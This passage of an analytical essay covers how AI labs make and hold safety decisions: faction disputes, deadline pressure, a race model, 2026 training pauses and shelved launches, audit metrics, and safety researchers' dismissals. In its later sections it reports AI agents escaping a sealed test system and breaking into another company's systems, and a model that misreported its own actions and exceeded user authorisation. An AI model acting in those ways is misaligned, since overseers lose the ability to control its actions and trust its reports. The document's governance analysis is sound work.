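The sides in this dispute were less stable than many people assumed when they saw it as a safety faction fighting a commercial one. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter three days later. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the company. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, but the company did not publish the full report. Helen Toner, another of the four directors who voted to remove Altman,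 said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown of trust was partly about safety.

Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, much as the slow computer companies waited for opponents to leave. But the dispute was over who should run the company, and it's unclear whether it delayed any test or safeguard. The clearest delay afterwards was to OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, which the company had planned for November and opened in January.

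The OpenAI crisis is better evidence about decision rights than about factions. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive and used it quickly, but their decision did not last because the staff and Microsoft, the company's main investor, would not accept it. A lab that gives its head of safety the right to block a launch should expect the same problem unless others have accepted beforehand that she may use it.

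Google's two AI research groups, which it later merged, are the best example of factional groups. Google started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014. For years the two had separate leaders and built separate language models. Brain built LaMDA and PaLM, while DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla. On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined the groups under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's research, became chief scientist. The merged lab released its first Gemini models on 6 December, about seven and a half months later.

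Work seems to have sped up after Google removed duplication and named one leader, but the new structure may explain only part of the speedup. Google was also responding to a competitor it feared, and it put more people and computing power into one project. The case is also about building models, so it doesn't show that safety decisions became faster or better.

The separate groups had also produced valuable research. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that the large models of the time, including DeepMind's own, had been trained on too little data for their size. Less than a week later, Google announced Brain's PaLM, a very large model of the kind this result called into question. A single group with one plan might have taken longer to find the mistake, though nobody can know that.

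None of the three cases contains a well-documented safety decision that was delayed by arguments between factions. Such delays would normally stay inside the company, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that they are rare. A lab should therefore check its own records before it blames factions for slow decisions.

### When "faction" means inconvenient dissent

An executive who wants to launch can describe anyone who objects as part of a faction. The head of marketing at First raised his objections with other people instead of the chairman because he expected to be "labeled a foot-dragger". NASA's managers could have said the same about the engineers who kept asking for photographs of Columbia's wing.

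Research on conflict supports such an executive less than it can seem to. UIC Business' *The Myth of Productive Conflict* describes an updated meta-analysis in which every type of conflict, including disagreement about the work itself, was associated with worse team performance. But struggling teams probably argue more, so poor performance may cause some of the conflict. The performance measures that Zhang and Chen combined also include grades, bonuses, productivity and supervisors' ratings, none of which would show that an argument had prevented a disaster.

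A lab can partly avoid the problem by classifying each period of delay instead of the people who asked for it. These questions help:

- Can the person who wants more time name a result that would change the decision, and say when she will have it?
- At the end of the week, does anybody know something new about the model or its safeguards?
- Would she accept the same evidence if the other group had produced it?
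- If her own group got the right to decide tomorrow, would she still want the extra time?

Someone who isn't involved can check the third by removing the names from both groups' reports and comparing their methods. The last is hard to verify but often the most revealing, because a person whose objection disappears once she is in charge was probably objecting to something else.

By these standards, Anthropic's April 2026 freeze on changes to its training environments was warranted, because the company used the month to rebuild a system and found problems while doing so. Many real delays are only partly warranted. In the 21-day dispute, the six days of testing were mostly warranted, but the meetings about methods mostly were not.

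People who want to release a model should have to answer the same questions. They often share a manager, a deadline and a bonus, so they can form a faction as easily as the evaluators can. If a product leader can't name any result that would make her delay the release, her group is also treating the decision as a contest.

The questions can still be unfair to someone who has good reason to worry but no test to offer. An experienced evaluator may notice that a model behaves oddly before she can explain why it matters. The lab could give her two days and some computing power to develop a test. Somebody other than the person responsible for the launch date should approve this, or she will be in the same position as the Columbia engineers, who had to prove the danger before they could get the evidence.

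### Ending a dispute within a week or so

The lab in the 21-day example could have prevented most of its delay by writing one page on the first day and sending it to both groups.

| Item | What the page contains |
|---|---|
| Question | With the best tools either group has, does the model solve at least 20 of the 40 tasks? |
| Evidence | One joint run, using tools and scoring rules that both groups agree on before it starts |
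| Deadline | Noon on day 8 |
| Decider | The head of safety, by the end of day 9 |
| Dissent | Up to one page each, sent to everyone who receives the decision |

Writing down a specific question, such as whether the model completes 20 of 40 tasks, helps because it will have only one answer once the run is over. If the groups ask only "Is the model safe?", each can answer according to its own idea of danger. They may still reasonably disagree about whether 20 is the right number, but they should have that argument before they see the score, when neither knows which answer will help its side.

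Agreeing on the method beforehand also gives people less reason to defend their own tests. Some scientists who disagree work this way and call it adversarial collaboration. In the example, the first group would probably have learned on day 2 that the second had better tools, when it could still use that information without embarrassment.

Recording dissent lets people who lose an argument stop fighting it. Each dissenter should write what she expects to go wrong and how the lab would notice, so that colleagues can later see whether she was right. This fails if nobody reads the dissent, so it should go to the same executives and directors as the decision, and the decision-maker should answer its main point in a sentence or two.

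Fast companies in Eisenhardt's study also settled related choices together. Triumph's executives planned for the worst outcome whenever they made a major decision, which one of them called "knowing your way out". When a lab decides to release a model, it could agree at the same meeting on what evidence would make it restrict access later and who would restrict it. An evaluator may accept a launch she has doubts about if she knows the lab will act on a specific warning sign. This works only if the lab hasn't published the model's weights.

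A lab can also weaken the faultline between its recruits before a dispute starts. If it hires five people from one rival, it can put them under different managers and have each run an early evaluation with someone from another background. It should also get new staff to discuss openly what they think the worst risks are, since Zhang and Chen's results suggest that sitting together doesn't remove deeper differences. Mixing people too thoroughly could destroy the two independent views that made them good reviewers, so the lab might let both groups keep some of their own methods.

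If the deadline passes without a decision, the release either goes ahead or waits by default, and the side that prefers the default can get it by stalling. The safer rule is still to wait, but to send the question to the chief executive the next morning, with both groups' evidence and the name of whoever missed the deadline. Neither side then gains much by prolonging the dispute.

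## Holding a safety decision against a release deadline

A lab can settle who decides and still release a model too soon, because the cost of waiting is easier to see than the cost of going ahead. Suppose a two-week delay loses $100 million in sales and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. On average the delay saves $200 million, twice what it costs. But in 99 cases out of 100 it doesn't change whether the accident happens, and the chief executive sees only the lost sales. Much of the accident's cost would also fall on people outside the company, so less of it would appear in the company's accounts.

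Rivals may not wait for a lab that delays a release. While Anthropic was holding back its next model in the autumn of 2026, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### A week to test GPT-4o

The best-known early example of a deadline shortening safety work is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety testing into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Unnamed employees said the company had sent out launch party invitations before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

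The reports of shortened testing in April 2025 were similar. Windows Central quoted someone familiar with the testing of the o3 model, who blamed OpenAI's success: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Both accounts rely on anonymous insiders, and neither identifies a danger that longer testing would have caught, but both describe testing being cut short to meet a fixed launch date.

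### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why a lab might skimp on safety even if everyone there fears a disaster. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

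A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The price is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the price:

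*ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. In the table, *μ* is 1, so the weakest possible team could just catch the strongest by dropping every precaution.

| Number of labs | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 75% | 88% |

Doubling the number of labs raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity between them. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when labs know more about capabilities. With two labs and an enmity of 1, it rises from 50% to 67% if each lab learns only its own capability, because a lab that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. It is also 67% if both labs know each other's capability as well as their own, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Real labs are closer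 to this last case because they publish benchmark scores within hours of a launch.

The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one prize, whereas real labs release AI systems every few weeks and a lab that loses one round can win the next. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but in practice a reliable system may also sell better. The model leaves out laws, lawsuits and customers who leave after an accident. It also treats each lab as a single decision-maker, so no head of safety can refuse to go along. The model explains well why a lab would be tempted to skip precautions, but not how often labs do so.

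### Five decisions to slow down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced delays in 2026 that went against this incentive, at least on their face.

| Decision | Who found the problem | Who decided | How long | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra (7 August) | Internal evaluators, with expert assessments | Not named | 25 days until the company confirmed the finding | No figure |
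| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own staff | Not named | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", no figure |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | OpenAI, after an agent reached the internet | Not named | No end date announced | No figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Internal testers | Not named, though the head of safety explained it | Indefinite | The October launch |
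| Anthropic delays pre-training (disclosed 26 October) | No incident, according to the company | Not named | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals |

The first decision comes closest to what a safety framework is meant to produce. After its testers got a worrying result, OpenAI slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted before it confirmed Astra's critical cyber abilities on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In the meantime, it applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and many training and evaluation jobs waited until staff had moved them to safer systems.

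OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after confirming the finding. The company had never announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether it delayed the launch or by how much.

The training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face as well as the Astra results. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed jobs to resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced these measures on 18 August. "We are very far from everything running back to normal," said Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as quoted by Forkast.

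Sam Altman, who has the final say under OpenAI's framework, wrote on X that "we have paused some frontier RL training", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). But the announcement doesn't make clear whether he ordered the pause himself, accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or approved something the research teams had already done. Each possibility would imply a quite different distribution of power at OpenAI.

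The September pause, which began after an agent got out of its sealed test system on 20 September, is less well documented. It covered all training, evaluation and tool use on the company's top models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Verge. It did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so the decision to shelve that model seems to have been separate.

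### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at long tasks and gave up less often when a task got hard. But it also reports that in internal tests the model more often misreported what it had done, went beyond what users had authorised and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

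In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and describing its work honestly. Jain's prominence suggests that the safety function had real influence over the decision. However, it is not clear from the published accounts whether Jain made the decision, what the bar was, or when OpenAI set it. A bar that OpenAI set before the tests would be much better evidence of a working process than one it chose after seeing the scores.

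The timing made the decision more damaging for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company's conference for software developers opened the next day and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept the underlying model and plans to train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so it preserved most of the work behind the cancelled launch.

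Jackson praises the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. Even if OpenAI chooses well this time, a trailing lab with more to gain might ignore similar results. He also argues against the suspicion that the cancellation was a stunt to make the model sound powerful, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and the publicity could easily have hurt the company.

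### Anthropic's six weeks and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to a specific incident, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued while Anthropic moved staff to safety work. The company also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

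Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as 12 weeks in 2025. The delay probably lost less progress than that, because the smaller experiments continued and may improve the delayed run.

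Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that outsiders can't check the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see the day training starts. The commentary still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is also better evidence than the essay because in it Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a cost.

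Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. A major stock index was adding the company that day, and funds that track the index had to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

Anthropic has held models back for longer with less publicity. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. According to Tech Trenches, he also wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026.

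Amodei's essay also introduced a trial rule, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). When Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security research if they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. The wait gives people time to study a new model before using it to help build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend it.

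If a lab trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the cycle, while 60 to 90 days would take up between a third and a half. The shorter wait would therefore delay Anthropic little, but it may be too short for an evaluation that needs several rounds. The wait also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as safety research. Improving a model's ability to find software flaws could be classified either way. Anthropic has not publicly named the person who will decide such cases, or the person who will decide in January whether to extend the training delay.

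### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months before the essay. Under that version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

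Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful lab could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while rivals went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other labs safer. But any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. If they all do, they end up in the equilibrium of the race model, where each lab's caution is limited by the others'.

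Karnofsky (2024) offers a broader defence in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written before he joined Anthropic. He describes early safety commitments as a kind of minimum viable product, which a company should try out, find fault with and revise. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. By that standard, a changed promise should be judged by whether the new version solves a problem that the old one had. Dropping the pledge freed Anthropic from a promise that it thought it could not sensibly keep, but did not provide another way to ensure that a dangerous model is held back until its safeguards are ready.

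Critics also object that the new policy excludes the situation in which a promise to pause is most useful, when a rival is close behind and the lab has a lot to lose by stopping, since a lab with a comfortable lead needs less persuading. Tech Trenches made a similar objection to a later Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

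Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei has not explained how he would find that out. The events of August give some reason to worry. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks, Anthropic had disclosed training pauses of its own.

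The delay from November to January shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone without a written obligation. That counts against the harshest reading of the February change, that the company had decided never to stop. But the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in the case the old pledge covered, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and had not announced that any model lacked adequate safeguards. A harder test would come if an evaluation showed that a nearly finished model was too dangerous for its safeguards in the same week that a rival took the lead.

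OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is closer to that test, and a written rule was still in force in that case. OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not announce that it was using the clause.

### Accountability or pressure

The most favourable reading of these decisions is that accountability worked. Testers found problems before release, executives listened, and the companies gave up time and sales. Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra fit this reading best, because OpenAI's own testing revealed a fault in each model before customers had used it.

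The other reading is that incidents and public pressure forced the labs to act. OpenAI announced its August pause just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. Staff at AI companies had also signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result, and quoted a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped the labs would next time act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

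Altman denied that a single incident had caused the August decision. According to The Deep View, he told TIME that OpenAI's most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had begun a wider change in how labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since staff may have had the evidence for some time and only got executives to act on it after the attack.

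The timing of the two training pauses suggests that OpenAI was responding to pressure. It let training continue after the warning signs of May and June, and paused only after its agents had broken into another company's systems and the public knew about it. It paused again in September after another escape. If accountability had worked as intended, the early signs should have been enough to prompt a pause.

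OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for accountability, because the company has not linked the decision to any harm the model caused outside the company. But OpenAI made it during a scandal, when releasing a deceptive model would have been unusually embarrassing. No incident directly prompted Anthropic's delay, but it came after a summer of incidents and shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Neither case shows what the same people would have done in a year without these events.

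If a head of safety argued for a delay in 2026 and lost, the public record probably doesn't show it. Internal documents could help separate the two readings. A recommendation to pause written before 11 July would support the first, and a draft that changed after the senator's threat would support the second. On the present evidence, the training pauses show mainly that an incident gives safety staff more influence. None of the five decisions has a named decider, so they can't show whether naming one makes a lab better at holding a decision.

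### Protecting the decision from the calendar

A lab should settle some things before a launch is close, when nobody yet knows whom the rules will inconvenience.

Labs need to protect evaluation time in their schedules. Suppose a lab plans 15 working days of testing between the end of training and the launch. If training finishes ten working days late and the launch date doesn't move, the evaluators get five days, about what GPT-4o's testers reportedly had. The lab can avoid this by waiting until the evaluators have the final model, then setting the launch for 15 working days after they received it. The marketing team will dislike this because it can't book a venue in advance, but it can plan an event that doesn't depend on one model. Testing earlier versions during training also helps, provided the evaluators repeat the most important tests on the version that customers will get.

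The lab should also set its criteria before the results arrive. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, it might decide that the model may misreport its actions in no more than one task in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit, the evaluators need about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is about 5%. If the schedule leaves time for only 300, the lab should find that out months before the launch, when it can still add time or computing power. If it later has good reason to change a criterion, such as a faulty test, it should record who made the change and whether that person had seen the scores.

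When the chief executive overrides advice to wait, she should write a page before the launch setting out the advice, the evidence she reads differently and the result that would make her withdraw the model. The page should go to the board and to the people who gave the advice. It takes an hour to write and does little to stop someone determined to launch, but it puts the risk in writing alongside the sales forecast. Executives may press the head of safety to soften her advice so that they have nothing to override, so the lab should keep the first draft of that advice. A rival's launch the day before should not be enough reason to override the advice, since it gives no information about whether the lab's own model is safe.

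Someone also needs the authority to extend a delay. Otherwise, people who want to resume can treat the planned end date as permission. In the imaginary lab, the head of safety could extend a delay once, for up to two weeks, if she names the test or repair that needs the time. The chief executive would decide on any further extension, and the board would receive the reasons. Work would stay paused until the person with authority over the delay signed a restart, so a missed meeting couldn't end it.

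The same rule should also prevent an endless delay. Anthropic could have published the conditions that had to be met in January before pre-training could start, such as an outside team trying for two weeks to steal a dummy set of weights and failing. If the team failed and the alignment tests also met their criteria, anyone who wanted to wait longer would have to give a new reason. If the team stole the weights, the head of training would know before she reserved the chips that there would be a further delay, and roughly how long the repair would take.

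## Checking whether the arrangement works

Six months after a lab names its deciders and enlarges its safety team, someone should check whether safety decisions have improved. The six measures below are closer to measuring results than headcount and spending, which are the easiest figures to collect but only show what the lab put in. People can game all six, so the head of safety should not collect them. Internal audit is a better choice.

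| Measure | Definition | Evidence needed | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a named owner | Share of safety decisions that had one named decider before work on them began | Dated versions of the decision list | Name one executive for everything, or add names afterwards |
| Vacancy | Share of days on which key safety posts had no permanent holder | Staff records | Call a stand-in permanent, or abolish the post |
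| Time to a decision | Days from a worrying finding to a signed decision | Dates on test results and decisions | Start the clock late, or leave hard cases open so they never enter the average |
| Evaluations finished in time | Share of planned evaluations whose results reached the decider before she decided | The test plan and the date of each report | Plan fewer or easier tests |
| Overrides with reasons | Share of rejected safety recommendations for which the decider wrote reasons before acting | First drafts of the advice, and the signed reasons | Press the adviser to soften her advice, so there is nothing to override |
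| Corrective actions completed | Share of repairs that someone outside the team confirmed by the deadline | Tests run after the repair | Count a repair as done once someone has ordered it |

Good scores don't show that the decisions were right, since a careless head of safety could do well on ownership and speed. The lab can partly check the decisions themselves by giving the evidence from a few old ones to an expert who doesn't know the outcome, and comparing her conclusions with the originals.

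### A lab that doubled its safety staff

Suppose the imaginary lab doubles its safety staff at the start of July and compares the two halves of the year. It has five key safety posts, so each half has 910 post-days.

| | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 60 | 120 |
| Safety decisions | 30 | 60 |
| Decisions with a named owner | 27 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| Vacant post-days | 45 (5%) | 182 (20%) |
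| Average time from finding to decision | 6 days | 15 days |
| Evaluations finished before the decision | 36 of 40 (90%) | 72 of 96 (75%) |
| Overrides with written reasons | 4 of 4 | 5 of 9 |
| Corrective actions completed on time | 18 of 20 (90%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |

The head of safety could truthfully tell the board that her larger team made twice as many decisions and finished twice as many evaluations in time. But each decision took two and a half times as long, and the number of worrying findings awaiting a decision on a typical day rose from about one in the first half of the year (30 × 6 ÷ 182) to about five in the second.

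To find out why delays have grown, the lab needs to know how long each stage took. Suppose its records show that average testing time rose from three days to five, the wait for computing power from one day to two, and the wait for a decision from two days to eight. The extra testing may be warranted delay, because the lab was learning about its models, but it learned nothing from the six extra days spent waiting for a decision.

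Missing owners explain part of the slowdown. In the second half, decisions with a named owner took nine days on average, and those without one took 29. If owners had still been named for 90% of decisions, the average would have been 11 days (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 29) instead of 15. So naming owners might cut the average by up to four days, though probably by less, since people may have avoided owning the hardest decisions.

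Even decisions with owners had slowed, from an average of five days to nine. One of the five key posts was empty from July to December, so four people owned 42 decisions, whereas five had owned 27. The lab had hired evaluators who produced more findings, but it had fewer people to decide what to do about them. It should fill the empty post and let deputies take the smaller decisions before it hires more evaluators.

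### Staff warnings as evidence

These measures count only what somebody has recorded, and staff often notice problems before anyone records them. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the letter relies on the New York Times for this account.

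If the account is accurate, the employees identified a weakness that mattered a few months later. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the episode, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees' view that better monitoring was possible, although an attack is easier to catch when a monitor's designers already know about it.

A lab should log a warning much like a test result, with the date, who heard it, what would confirm it and what the lab did next. A warning deserves more weight if it comes from someone who has seen the problem directly and if colleagues have independently noticed the same thing. The total number of warnings is harder to interpret, because a fall could mean fewer problems or that people have become afraid to speak.

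Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because people had put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's sample size and question framing, and found that this section of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A head of safety will usually learn more from one employee who can identify a specific problem, such as an unmonitored machine, than from an average of 200 opinions.

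Some warnings reach the public only through a lawsuit. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. He sued in a California state court in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His allegations were untested when he filed the suit, and they cannot yet count as evidence of why he lost his job.

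### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been arguing inside the company against model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from people. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

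The researchers say OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had got into an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked its IT staff to remove it, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the three denied mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures, according to Financial Express. They said former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to discuss with outside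 experts.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its 9 October statement, the company said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Later reporting traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that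 some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research.

Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. Wang said she had been told this access was the reason for her dismissal, so the spokeswoman's statement makes it harder to see what Wang had done wrong.

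The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the separate explanations look like pretexts, partly because OpenAI fired all three researchers in meetings at the same hour. But simultaneous dismissals would also be normal at the end of a single investigation. OpenAI could plausibly have investigated because of the leak rather than to silence critics, though the leak doesn't show that any of the three did anything wrong. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company enforced more strictly against people it found troublesome.

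Better evidence would include the wording of each rule, the message or document that broke it, and what happened to other employees who did the same thing. An independent reviewer could examine this evidence without publishing any secrets in it. The House Democrats asked OpenAI for some of it, including what the researchers had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November.

The dismissals may discourage warnings whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can protect herself only by avoiding anything similar, including authorised conversations with outside assessors. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI could test his claim by comparing how often its staff contacted assessors and filed safety concerns before and after October.

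### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who give such warnings if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

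The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

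METR and Redwood Research are not on the list, and neither are journalists. SB 53 would therefore probably not protect Korbak's or Balesni's conversations with outside researchers, even if those conversations were harmless and part of their work. Their warnings to executives might be protected, but the two men would have to connect those warnings to a specific danger. That would be difficult to do with a general concern that future models will be harder to monitor. Kim lost his job before the law took effect, so he has to rely on other protections.

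A safety evaluator can also have good reason to worry about a danger well below the law's threshold. A lab that wants to hear about small problems has to protect more people than SB 53 requires.

### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can calculate very few of the six measures. They can use press reports to estimate how long a post at OpenAI stood vacant, but they can't see when a finding reached the person who had to act on it. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee, could see this. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Amodei wanted the evaluators to be able to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". That would include checking who makes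 decisions and whether those people follow the company's rules.

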